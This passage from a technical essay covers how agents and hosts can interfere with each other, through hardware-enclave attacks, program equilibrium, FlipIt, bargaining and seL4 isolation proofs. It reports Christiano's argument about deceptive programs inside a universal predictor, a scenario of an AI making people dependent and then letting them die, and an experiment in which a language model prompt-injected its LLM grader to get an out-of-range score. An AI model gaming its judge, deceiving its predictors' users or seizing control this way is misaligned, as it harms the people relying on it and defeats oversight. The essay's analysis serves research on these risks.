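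The failure may never occur in practice, because it requires an uncomputable sequence that joint AIXI might never choose. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 also fixes the problem for deterministic environments. However, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses the missing probability to represent death, so an agent that uses the rescaled predictions expects to live forever.

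Meulemans and colleagues add that joint AIXI probably doesn't meet even the weak standard of computability that its hypotheses must meet, so it may be unable to predict its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an agent that uses a "reflective oracle", a device that puts the agent and the environments it considers at the same level of computability, so its hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. This helps with the missing second agent, but the design still assumes unlimited computing power and includes no method for protecting an agent from its host.

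### Hosts with aims of their own

Computer security researchers took up hosts with goals in the 1990s, when they expected *mobile agents* to become common. These are programs that travel from one computer to another to do a job, such as comparing prices. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort the threats into four classes:

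| Attacker | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Its host | A visiting program uses up the host's memory |
| A host | An agent running on it | The host reads or changes the visitor's data |
| An agent | Another agent on the same host | One visitor impersonates another |
| An outsider | The agents or their host | Someone copies an agent in transit and sends it again |

The second class is the *malicious host problem*. An ordinary computer has to read a program's instructions and data to run it, so the usual access rules cannot hide them from the host.

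Suppose a mobile agent looks for a flight costing at most 500 dollars. The first airline quotes 400, and the agent stores this price and moves to a second airline's computer. The second airline would sell the ticket for 350, but it reads the agent's memory, quotes 399 and makes the sale, so the buyer pays an extra 49 dollars. It could also change the stored quote from 400 to 600 and charge 500. In both cases the agent correctly picks the lowest price it knows about.

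The first airline could prevent the change by adding a digital signature to its quote. It could also encrypt the quote so that only the buyer can read it, but then the agent can't compare prices until it returns to the buyer. Another option is to send copies of the agent to several hosts and compare the results, which works only if enough of the hosts are honest. These methods protect particular records but don't stop a host from studying how the agent decides.

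### Encrypted programs and sealed processors

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998), Sander and Tschudin questioned the assumption that a host must understand the program it runs. They proposed that the host could compute with encrypted functions and return an encrypted result.

A toy version of the RSA encryption system shows how someone can calculate with numbers they can't read. To encrypt a number, the owner cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 leaves a remainder of 31. The host multiplies the encrypted numbers to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. The host has done the multiplication without decrypting anything. (Real systems use far larger numbers, and RSA in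 this bare form is not secure.)

This toy system can only multiply. In 2009 Craig Gentry built the first *fully homomorphic* encryption scheme, which can carry out any computation on encrypted data. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted values, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt, so the scheme has to refresh them regularly. In an early implementation by Gentry and Halevi (2011), one refresh took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the level of security. Later schemes are far faster, but encrypted computation is often still thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, which makes it a poor fit for large AI models.

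Encryption also doesn't prevent the host from stopping the agent, feeding it false inputs or restarting it from an old copy. Other techniques can prove that the host did the calculation correctly, but they require more computation and can't force the host to do it. The agent's decisions are encrypted too, so someone with the key has to decrypt them before they have any effect. If B ran this way in the tournament, the organiser couldn't read its move without the key.

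Secure processors are much faster. They keep a program's data readable only inside the processor chip and encrypt whatever they send to the memory chips. They can also provide *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running, so that the program's owner can check it before sending any secrets. The owner no longer has to trust the host's operating system, but must trust the processor's manufacturer and rely on the signing keys staying secret.

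In 2025 De Meulemeester and colleagues, in *Battering RAM*, broke this protection on both Intel and AMD processors with a device costing about 50 dollars, placed between the processor and its memory. The device behaves normally while the computer starts up and later redirects the processor's reads and writes. An attacker could use it to replay old encrypted data. For example, a host could make Grudger forget a defection by saving the encrypted record from before the defection and putting it back afterwards, even without being able to read it.

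Two other attacks, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, relied on the processors always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way. Researchers could recognise repeated values and recover signing keys by watching the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* worked on newer systems with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. A host with a stolen key can claim to be running an agent inside a secure processor while running it without that protection.

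All three attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from those their products are meant to resist. That exclusion is reasonable if the danger comes from another customer on the same server, but it matters more if the agent needs protection from the company that owns the server.

### Programs that attack their simulator

A guest can also attack its host. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer, and a bug in the imitation can let a program inside it reach the real machine. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed one such bug, VENOM, in the imitation floppy-disk drive that several virtual-machine products shared. A guest could send the drive enough data to overflow its memory and potentially run code on the host.

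Simulating an opponent carries the same risk, because the simulator has to run code that the opponent chose. The code might never finish, or might behave well only when it detects a simulation. If two players simulate each other, both can run forever, since each simulation contains another.

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in which every program received its opponent's source code before choosing a move. This is the setting of *program equilibrium*, the theory of games between programs that can read each other. Some of the 21 entries were intricate, but according to Mennen's results, the three best ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected more often than it cooperated.

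This looks like Orseau and Ring's coin-flipper winning in practice, but randomness does not beat every simulator. Suppose A simulates B once and then copies the simulated move. With the payoffs used earlier, a B that always cooperates scores 3. If B flips a fair coin each time it runs, its real move and A's copied move are independent, so the four possible outcomes are equally likely and B averages

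$$\frac{5+3+1+0}{4}=2.25$$

The random programs' success depended on the other entries, and perhaps on luck. The tournament had only 21 entries, so it is better evidence that its clever programs used the source code poorly than that reading source code is useless.

### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger way for simulated agents to affect their host in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). His argument concerns an ideal predictor that, like the one inside AIXI, gives more weight to shorter programs.

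Some short programs compute universes with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in some of those universes. The inhabitants could work out that predictors elsewhere give weight to their universe's output. If they want to influence those predictors' worlds, they can try to control the part of their universe that a predictor would read as output. They would use it to make correct predictions for a long time, perhaps by simulating the predictor's world, and then make a false one when an important decision depended on it.

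The argument depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose the shortest honest program that predicts the data is 1,000 bits long, and the program containing the inhabitants is 990. The second program starts with 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as much weight as the first. This ratio stays the same as long as both programs predict correctly, so at the critical moment the predictor favors the inhabitants' prediction.

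Christiano argues that the inhabitants' program might be shorter than the honest one. The honest program has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the predictor's data come from. The inhabitants can find that place themselves by looking for predictors whose decisions matter, so their program has to specify only the laws of their own universe and the location of its output.

One objection is that the inhabitants face a similar penalty, because they have a limited number of outputs and must divide their influence among many predictors. If they spread it evenly over 1,024 equally attractive targets, each would receive 1/1,024 of the weight, which would cancel the 10-bit advantage in the example. Nobody has calculated the real lengths, which also depend on the programming language the predictor uses to measure them.

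A deterministic program that makes a false prediction also loses all its weight as soon as the predictor sees the true outcome. Ring and Orseau use the result that a predictor of this type makes about −log ρ(*q*) errors in an environment *q* with prior probability ρ(*q*). With an honest program of 1,000 bits, the predictor makes about 1,000 errors over its lifetime. This guarantee is strong if all errors are equally harmful, but much weaker if the inhabitants can choose when the errors happen, because a single false prediction could lead to an irreversible decision.

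The most practical objection is that no real predictor can run these programs. Each one would have to simulate a universe long enough for a civilisation to evolve and simulate the predictor's world, and any method that penalised slow programs would give it very little weight. The argument is therefore much stronger for the uncomputable ideal than for any existing machine. A more modest worry still applies to real systems, because one that searches through many possible programs might select a program that pursues its own goal and predicts well only while that helps it.

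If the inhabitants succeeded, they would do so without exploiting a bug, because the predictor would run their program correctly and weigh its output by the intended rule. They would be more like a liar with a good reputation than a guest that escapes from a virtual machine. As their host, the predictor could in principle inspect or delete their program, but the ideal predictor's rule does not depend on why a program makes its predictions.

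## What the option to interfere does to a game

Game theory predicts what players will do from their available moves and the payoffs for each combination of moves. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs, it predicts that both defect and score 1. The prediction changes if the programs can read each other before they move, and changes again if they can attack each other.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

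Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies players who submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing moves themselves. The computer stores each program as a file, so either program can read the other's text before it chooses. Tennenholtz's main example does the following:

> If my opponent's program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the files match and each player scores 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and scores at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, and they cooperate even though the game has no later rounds in which to punish a defection. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to papers by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

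Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that programs that read each other can also sustain any payoffs that some pair of strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In this game that minimum is 1. For example, both players could submit a program that makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate 40 percent of the time, and that defects against any other program. Player 1 then averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 4.2. Player 1 does badly, but it would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. The theory shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict how the players will share the gains.

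Comparing texts is also a crude test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Later designs test behaviour instead. One in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.1, this takes ten runs on average. A program that always defects would get an average payoff of only 1.4 against this design, so a player has no reason to replace a cooperating program with it. The design still carries the usual risks of simulating an opponent.

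In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. If this distribution is the same for every opponent, the players face the ordinary game and defect. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that simulated selection settled on. Duclaux and colleagues caution that more transparency isn't always good, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude.

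### Taking away the safe computer

Tennenholtz's result depends on three properties of the shared computer. Programs can read each other's files but not write to them, each file is a true copy of the program that runs, and the computer runs the programs in the same way no matter who wins.

Suppose programs can write as well. An attacking program could overwrite its opponent with "cooperate" and then defect, as Mind Controller does. Its text differs from the exact-copy program's, so an exact-copy program that runs first will notice the difference and defect. If the attacker runs first, the comparison never happens. With a fair coin deciding which program runs first, and each move final once the program has made it, the average scores for A and B are:

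| | B submits the exact-copy program | B submits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits the exact-copy program** | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 3 |
| **A submits the attacker** | 3 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Attacking never scores less than the exact-copy program here, and it scores 2 more if the opponent attacks too. Two cautious players would therefore both attack and get 2.5 each instead of 3. Running first also becomes an advantage, which it wasn't in the original game. If A runs first with probability *q*, attacking an exact-copy program earns it 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is more than 3 whenever *q* is above one half.

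A program that can't write to its opponent may still be able to forge the file its opponent reads. Suppose A shows B the code of the exact-copy program but actually runs a program that defects. B finds a match and cooperates, so A scores 5 and B scores 0. If a fraction *f* of the matching files are forgeries, B averages 3(1 − *f*) by trusting matches and 1 by always defecting, since honest opponents would read B's true file and defect in return. Trusting matches is better for B until two-thirds of them are forged. But every opponent that can forge its file scores 5 instead of 3 by doing so, so nothing in the payoffs keeps the fraction below two-thirds.

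The computer can also break the equilibrium. Tennenholtz treats it only as a tool for running the programs. If A's owner controls it, the computer can run two identical programs, get "cooperate" from both, and record A's move as a defection. No change to B's program would help, because the punishment that sustains the equilibrium is also an instruction the computer has to carry out. B's owner can only decide whether to submit a program at all.

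### Fighting over one computer

Attacks in these examples take no time or money and settle the game at once. Real attackers have to spend both, and their victims can recover. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a contest between a defender and an attacker for one resource, such as a password, an encryption key or a whole computer. If the resource is the computer that runs B, the attacker moves by breaking in and B's owner moves by reinstalling the software.

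Either player can take control of the resource at any time by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who was in control only by moving, and the move is wasted if that player was already in control. Each player's payoff is the fraction of time it holds the resource, minus a fixed amount times the number of moves it makes per unit of time.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals and start at random moments. The defender moves $a_0$ times per unit of time and the attacker $a_1$ times, with $a_1$ no larger than $a_0$. Consider the gap between two of the defender's moves, which lasts $1/a_0$. The attacker moves during this gap with probability $a_1/a_0$. Its move is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so on average it keeps control for half of it. The attacker therefore holds the resource for a fraction $a_1/(2a_0)$ of the time. If a move costs the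 defender $k_0$ and the attacker $k_1$, their payoffs are

$$\beta_0 = 1-\frac{a_1}{2a_0}-k_0a_0, \qquad \beta_1 = a_1\left(\frac{1}{2a_0}-k_1\right)$$

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own rate. Suppose moving reduces the defender's payoff less than moving reduces the other player's, so that $k_0 < k_1$.

1. The attacker's payoff is its rate multiplied by the bracket. If the bracket is positive, the attacker should speed up, and if it is negative, the attacker should stop. A steady rate between these extremes requires the bracket to be zero, which gives $a_0 = 1/(2k_1)$.
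2. The defender's payoff is highest where its derivative with respect to $a_0$ is zero. This means $a_1/(2a_0^2) = k_0$, or $a_1 = 2k_0a_0^2$.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives $a_1 = k_0/(2k_1^2)$.

Each player's rate depends on the other's costs. The defender moves just often enough to make attacking pointless, and the attacker moves just often enough to keep the defender from slowing down. (Neither player can do better by changing which of them is faster.)

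With $k_0 = 1$ and $k_1 = 2$, the defender moves every 4 units of time and the attacker every 8. The attacker holds the resource a quarter of the time, which is worth 0.25, and spends 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 on moves, for a net payoff of 0. The defender holds it three-quarters of the time and also spends 0.25 on moves, for a net payoff of 0.5.

The resource is worth 1 per unit of time, so the players spent half of its value on moves that produced nothing and only changed who was in control. In general, together they waste a fraction $k_0/k_1$ of the value. If attacks cost ten times as much as repairs, they waste a tenth. If the costs are equal, they waste all of it and both net zero. Reducing both costs by the same factor doesn't help, because the players then move more often.

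Regular timing is a good choice only against an opponent that can't learn it. van Dijk and colleagues also consider an attacker that learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved. If the defender moves every 4 units, this attacker could move just after each repair and hold the resource almost all the time. It would net about 0.5, and the defender would lose about 0.25. The defender can prevent this by drawing the waits between its moves from an exponential distribution, so that its next move is equally likely at every moment, however long ago it last moved.

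The model leaves out a good deal. Every attack succeeds completely, and the resources a move requires never change. It also counts only time in control, although an attacker who holds B's computer for one second may copy a secret, which B can't undo by reinstalling.

### What each side gets without a deal

Both players in the example could do better by agreeing not to fight. The defender might keep the resource and give the attacker 0.1 per unit of time. The defender would then get 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the attacker would get 0.1 instead of 0. How much the attacker can demand depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail.

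One standard answer to such problems, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If they are dividing a fixed amount of money and value it equally, each gets its fallback payoff plus half of whatever the deal saves. Applied to FlipIt, this gives:

| Without a deal | Defender and attacker without a deal | Defender and attacker with a deal |
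|---|---|---|
| Nobody can attack | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| They fight, with costs of 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| They fight, with equal costs | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| They fight, with costs of 2 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

In the second row, the attacker gains 0.25 from being able to attack, although attacking itself earns it nothing. The moves never happen, so someone who watched only the players' behaviour would see a voluntary payment and no interference. The table also shows that cheaper moves improve a player's position in the talks, so players might spend money on attack and defence that they never mean to use.

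Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that bargaining theory has neglected this problem. The usual solutions treat the disagreement point as fixed, but in real talks one party can often change what the other gets without a deal. John Nash acknowledged this in 1953, three years after proposing his solution. Critch proposes basing the disagreement point on boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a family's home or a computer network's firewall. If talks fail, each side withdraws behind its boundary and uses what it has there. In the example, the defender would keep the computer and the attacker would get nothing from it, as in the first row of the table.

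But a party strong enough to break the boundary has little reason to accept this starting point. In the last row, the attacker would net 0.5 by fighting and could expect 0.75 from a deal, but under Critch's proposal it would start from 0. In the second row, it would get nothing from fighting, so it would give up only the payment. The proposal is therefore hardest to enforce against strong attackers, which is when the defender needs it most.

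Critch partly anticipates this by asking what protects a boundary. The boundary might be physically strong, in which case attacks take a lot of resources and the parties are close in strength. A social convention might protect it. Or the parties might have agreed to respect it behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which of them would be the attacker. With costs of 1 and 2, a player with an even chance of either role would average 0.5 if both respected the boundary and 0.25 if they fought, so it would agree to respect the boundary. But an attacker that already knows its role can ignore what it would have agreed to.

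A convention looks more promising. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* argues from game theory that such norms can last. To deter an attacker that nets 0.5 by fighting, the norms would have to reduce its payoff from a violation by more than 0.5, for instance because other agents would stop dealing with it. That penalty works only if there are other agents whose business the attacker needs. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reports that Mark Miller, a computer security researcher, considers gross imbalance of power the central problem of AI safety and trusts in good security rather than an absence of threats. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Critch, imagined talks that fail in stages. The parties move from trade towards conflict, and at each step they bargain again from less comfortable boundaries.

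Respect for boundaries can also leave one side with very little. A commenter on the compilation described an AI that runs the whole economy until people can't manage without it, then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The AI has crossed no one's boundary and everyone can still go home, but they will die without those systems.

### Commitments and hidden attacks

The defender in FlipIt can do better than its equilibrium payoff of 0.5 if it can commit to a schedule in advance. van Dijk and colleagues show that an attacker who can't observe the defender's moves should give up if the defender moves more often than $1/(2k_1)$, which is 0.25 in the example. The defender would then keep the computer all the time and get a payoff of almost 0.75. But once the attacker has gone, the defender can raise its payoff by moving less often, which gives the attacker a reason to return. The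 defender therefore needs to make its schedule credible, for example with automatic reinstallation that nobody can easily switch off.

Attackers can use commitments too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the ability to commit "dual-use" because a device that makes promises believable does the same for threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if the victim believes that paying will bring the data back. Their example of a dangerous commitment is Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it left little chance to correct a mistake. They also note that programs that read each other's code, the most direct way for software to make a commitment believable, have no practical applications yet.

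An AI agent that carries a commitment can become a target. Hammond and colleagues warn that attackers could use an agent to extract its owner's secrets or to act against its owner. They also ran a small experiment to test whether a model would attack an agent that judged its work. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried when told that humans would score them. The experiment shows a player changing its strategy when the judge is open to attack, but it is weak evidence of how often models without this training would do so, because the documents had taught the model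 the trick.

Hidden attacks also make deals hard to keep. Suppose the defender agrees to pay 0.25 and both players promise to stop moving. The attacker could take the money, seize the computer once and hold it indefinitely, because the defender learns who is in control only by moving. A careful defender would keep moving, which would waste part of what the deal was meant to save. Hammond and colleagues note that cooperation often depends on detecting and punishing hostile acts, and suggest remedies such as tamper-evident logs. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, describes a variant by Pham and Cid in which players can test whether they are in control before they pay to move. A cheap test would let the defender stop paying as soon as the attacker broke the deal, provided that whoever controls the computer can't falsify the result.

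## Why isolation is hard to prove

If a computer reliably isolated two players from each other, they would have no reason to fight over it or to pay each other not to. Manheim observes that direct interference threatens embedded agents but not dualistic ones, which suggests that embedded agents will find it harder to get a guarantee of isolation.

A dualistic model contains no route for direct interference, so isolation needs no proof. For embedded agents, isolation is a claim about the world. To prove it, one has to show that every physical interaction between the two agents is either harmless or accounted for by the designer. This includes interactions that nobody has thought of, and an attacker needs only one that was left open.

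This comparison isn't quite fair. A formula with no term for heat can't be used to prove anything about a computer that gets hot. Applying the dualistic result to two programs on a real machine requires showing that the machine behaves like the formula, which is the same claim about every physical interaction. This assumption is only implicit in the dualistic model.

A defender can also rule out routes without listing them, by proving that B's part of the machine's state never depends on A's. Such a proof excludes every route through that state, known or unknown. The strongest example concerns seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and the processor, and so keeps programs apart.

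### What the seL4 proof covers

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference. They used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proof applies to code that people run, unlike Dullien's proof for a small server, which concerned an imaginary computer.

The kernel places programs in separate *partitions* and runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, so no partition can decide when another gets its turn. A policy defines which partitions may send information to which others. Murray and colleagues assume that all programs outside the kernel are malicious, work together, and were written with knowledge of the whole system's code.

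Write *s* ∼<sub>*p*</sub> *t* if two states of the machine, *s* and *t*, are the same in everything that partition *p* may observe. Let run(*s*) be the partition that is running in state *s*, and let *s*′ and *t*′ be states that can follow one step after *s* and *t*. The theorem is equivalent to a condition on single steps, for all states that the system can reach:

$$s\sim_p t \;\wedge\; s\sim_{\text{sched}} t \;\wedge\; \bigl(\text{run}(s)\leadsto p \Rightarrow s\sim_{\text{run}(s)} t\bigr)\;\Longrightarrow\; s'\sim_p t'$$

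The first two parts require the states to look the same to *p* and to the scheduler, which manages the rotation. The arrow ⇝ means "may send information to", so the third part applies only if the policy lets the running partition communicate with *p*. Suppose B is running and may not send information to A. If two states differ only in B's secret record, A's view is the same in both after B's step, whatever B did. An earlier proof covers the other half of direct interference by showing that a program can change only what its access rights allow.

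The new proof took about 51 person-months and 27,756 lines. It also relied on an earlier proof that the C code does what its specification requires, which took about 25 person-years. With the 10 person-months for the proof about access rights, the total was about 30 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 lines of C. In *seL4*, a set of reading notes on the paper, Reid calls the new proof the first really convincing one of its kind after more than 30 years of attempts.

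The work also uncovered leaks. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears, so a partition that gives up its own right could find out whether another partition still holds one. The leak surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. Murray and colleagues closed it by having the system keep a spare copy of each such right where no partition can reach it.

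The theorem depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The processor, the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct | The machine might not run the program that the proof describes |
| Devices can't access memory on their own | A could get a disk or network card to overwrite B |
| Only the timer can interrupt the processor | Interrupts meant for one partition could affect another |
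| Channels between partitions are permanent | Closing a one-way channel would send a signal backwards |

Researchers have since removed part of the first assumption. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler for that step. But *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists unverified start-up code, simplified cache models and unfinished proofs for multicore processors as remaining gaps.

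Murray and colleagues give an example of how a false assumption about hardware could undermine isolation. Suppose someone adapts seL4 to a new processor with extra registers, and the kernel neither reads these registers nor clears them when switching between partitions. One partition could leave a message there for the next. The proof might still hold, because its model doesn't include the registers.

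The proof also doesn't cover exact timing. A partition can start a kernel request just before its turn ends and so delay the next partition, which can measure the delay. Shared caches leak information in the ways that make Spectre possible.

### A correct program that leaks

It might seem enough to prove noninterference for a specification and then show that the program follows the specification. A two-line example shows why this can fail. The specification is:

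```
secret := B's next move
print either C or D
```

The programmer may choose how to pick the letter, and writes:

```
secret := B's next move
print secret
```

The program is correct, because it always prints a letter that the specification allows. But it reveals B's move to anyone who can see the output:

| B's next move | What the specification allows | What the program prints |
|---|---|---|
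| C | C or D | C |
| D | C or D | D |

The middle column is the same in both rows, so the specification satisfies noninterference, but the last column differs, so the program doesn't. Computer scientists call this the *refinement paradox*. A program *refines* a specification if it does only things that the specification allows, and it can do so without preserving noninterference. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the paradox with a random-number function that returns a secret.

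Paykin and colleagues' definition of an exploit can miss this leak too, because it lets a free choice in the source language match any one of its outcomes in the compiled program. By that standard, the source program could have printed the same letter.

Murray and colleagues avoided the paradox by removing from the specification every free choice that a user could observe, which took 23 of the 51 person-months. They found several places where the kernel settled such a choice using data that wasn't in the specification.

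This solution doesn't work for timing. The published description of a processor deliberately doesn't specify how long each instruction takes, so that manufacturers can make later models faster. A processor that takes longer when a secret bit is 1 is therefore a correct implementation, just like the program that prints the secret.

### Dividing, resetting and waiting

*Time protection* is an attempt to close timing channels without knowing exactly how long anything takes. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should provide it alongside the usual protection of memory, and built a version into seL4. It works as follows:

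1. **Divide the large caches.** An address in main memory determines which part of the cache can hold its data. The kernel gives A and B memory that corresponds to different parts, so neither can push out the other's data.
2. **Reset the rest.** The kernel can't divide the small caches and the predictors inside a processor core this way. It clears them whenever it switches from one partition to another.
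3. **Wait.** Clearing takes longer if the last program left more unsaved data. If it takes between 2 and 10 microseconds, for example, B could learn something about A from when its own turn starts. The kernel therefore always waits for the full 10.
4. **Copy the kernel.** Each partition gets its own copy, because a shared one would leave traces in the cache.

The reset helps only if A and B take turns on a core. If both run on one core at the same time, each can observe the other before the kernel clears anything, so the system must not let them share a core this way.

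Buckley and colleagues tested the last step. One program sent a 1 by making a particular request to the kernel and a 0 by doing nothing. Another program then timed the same request. With a shared kernel, each measurement carried 0.0096 bits, so a 256-bit key would need at least about 27,000 measurements. With separate kernels, the figure fell to 0.0001 bits, no more than they would expect from sampling error. This result is consistent with no leak, but also with one that would reveal the key after 2.6 million measurements, and only a proof can distinguish between the two.

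Ge's version left some leaks open because ordinary Intel-compatible and Arm processors have no instruction that resets everything. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a new instruction, fence.t, that clears the vulnerable state and makes the switching time independent of what ran before. On a simple open-source processor, it added 0.4 percent to the chip's area and took no longer than clearing the main data cache. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to a more complex core that reorders instructions, where it reduced performance by 1.0 percent.

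These figures come from the designers of fence.t, and each covers one processor. Commercial processors don't yet offer the instruction. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, says on its *Time Protection* page that complete time protection is not possible on present hardware. A working group for RISC-V, the open instruction set that both processors use, is considering whether to adopt fence.t.

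The waiting step also needs a reliable upper limit on the switching time, since a switch that overran it would leak again. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* reports an analysis of the entire kernel, but the results are not yet meaningful because the analysis uses placeholder values for instruction times.

### What a processor may reveal

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) pointed out that the seL4 proofs had no concept of time, but argued that time protection could still be proved for hardware that met a suitable *contract*, a list of properties that software designers can rely on. Buckley and colleagues worked out much of this contract. Among other things, the processor must be able to reset everything inside the core, and the time to reach an address in a large cache may depend only on addresses that compete for the same space. A processor that slows down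 when it is hot could violate the second condition, because A's work might heat it just before B's turn.

Given such hardware, Buckley and colleagues proved that time protection works if the kernel touches only memory belonging to the running partition and carries out each switch correctly. Their proof holds for any order of memory reads and writes, as long as the addresses stay within the permitted set and the running partition can't learn another's secrets from the order itself.

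Work on the proof exposed a flaw in an earlier defence. Ge had tried to put the cache into a known state by reading all the kernel's shared data at each switch. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can do this reliably unless the manufacturer reveals how the cache chooses which data to discard.

Another kind of contract specifies what each instruction may reveal. Let *L*(*p*, *s*) be everything that the contract allows program *p* to reveal when it starts in state *s*, and let *H*(*p*, *s*) be everything an attacker can measure on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states,

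$$L(p,s_1)=L(p,s_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;H(p,s_1)=H(p,s_2)$$

This divides the work between programmers, who show that *L* doesn't depend on their secrets, and the manufacturer, who shows that the processor reveals nothing more than *L*. Suppose a contract allows a processor to reveal which addresses a program uses and which way each decision goes, but not the numbers it calculates with. In the encryption program that Kocher attacked in 1996, *L* depends on the key, because the program performs an extra multiplication only if a digit of the key is 1. A version that always multiplies, and then selects the result it needs without a decision, removes this dependence. But in Kocher's attack, the time for a multiplication also depended on the numbers being multiplied. On such a processor, *H* can differ even when *L* is the same, so the processor breaks the contract.

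A *leakage contract* of this kind protects careful programs, but it can't stop a malicious one from leaking a secret through the memory addresses it accesses. Time protection is meant to confine malicious programs too, which matters if the agents on a shared machine might cooperate secretly.

### Results up to 2026

As of September 2026, nobody had completed the proof of time protection for seL4. In the original plan, the kernel's specification kept a running record of every address touched. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that this broke existing proofs, many of which assumed that nothing changed when the kernel read memory. More than 685 breakages remained after the team repaired some. The new plan is to use a fixed set of addresses for each partition and show that the kernel's references never point outside that set. The proofs for the specification and the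 C code are both in progress.

The end of a grant also delayed the work, which resumed in 2025. The work still depends on a new contract between hardware and software. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes the proof effort as relying "entirely" on that contract.

Moving from the specification to the C code raises another version of the refinement paradox. Two programs can give the same answers while touching different memory, for instance because one of them uses a lookup table. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove that the C code stays within its permitted addresses when this has been proved only for an equivalent program in another language.

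These proofs assume total isolation, which is of little use to agents that have to trade or play. Suppose A may send messages to B, but B may send nothing back. They share some memory, where A writes and B only reads. B's reads change what is in the cache, so A can time its next access and find out what B has read. Sison describes tests of three remedies on seL4:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| The kernel copies each message from A's memory to B's | Closes the leak, but adds about 19 to 34 percent per page of memory |
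| The kernel reserves part of the cache for shared memory | Wastes space, since typical Arm boards can divide the cache into only 16 parts |
| The kernel reads the shared memory at each switch, as Ge proposed | Still leaks if the shared memory is too large |

The last measurement confirms the flaw that Buckley and colleagues had found by reasoning. Sison's group has moved to an experimental processor that can reset selected parts of its large cache, and the group is adding the necessary waiting time.

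### Searching a design for unplanned routes

Few systems will get 30 person-years of proof. *Evaluating the Exploitability of Implicit Interactions in Distributed Systems* (Jaskolka, 2020) describes a method that designers can use before anyone writes the code to look for *implicit interactions*, which are ways components can affect one another that the designers didn't plan or expect.

The designer describes each component's behaviour in an algebraic language, including the signals it responds to and the variables it reads and writes. An interaction is a chain of components in which each affects the next, either by a signal or through a shared environment. The method compares every possible chain with those the designer intended and labels the rest implicit. In the tournament, A is meant to affect B only by sending a move to the tournament program, which passes it to B. If A can also write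 to a variable that B reads, the method lists the direct link from A to B as implicit.

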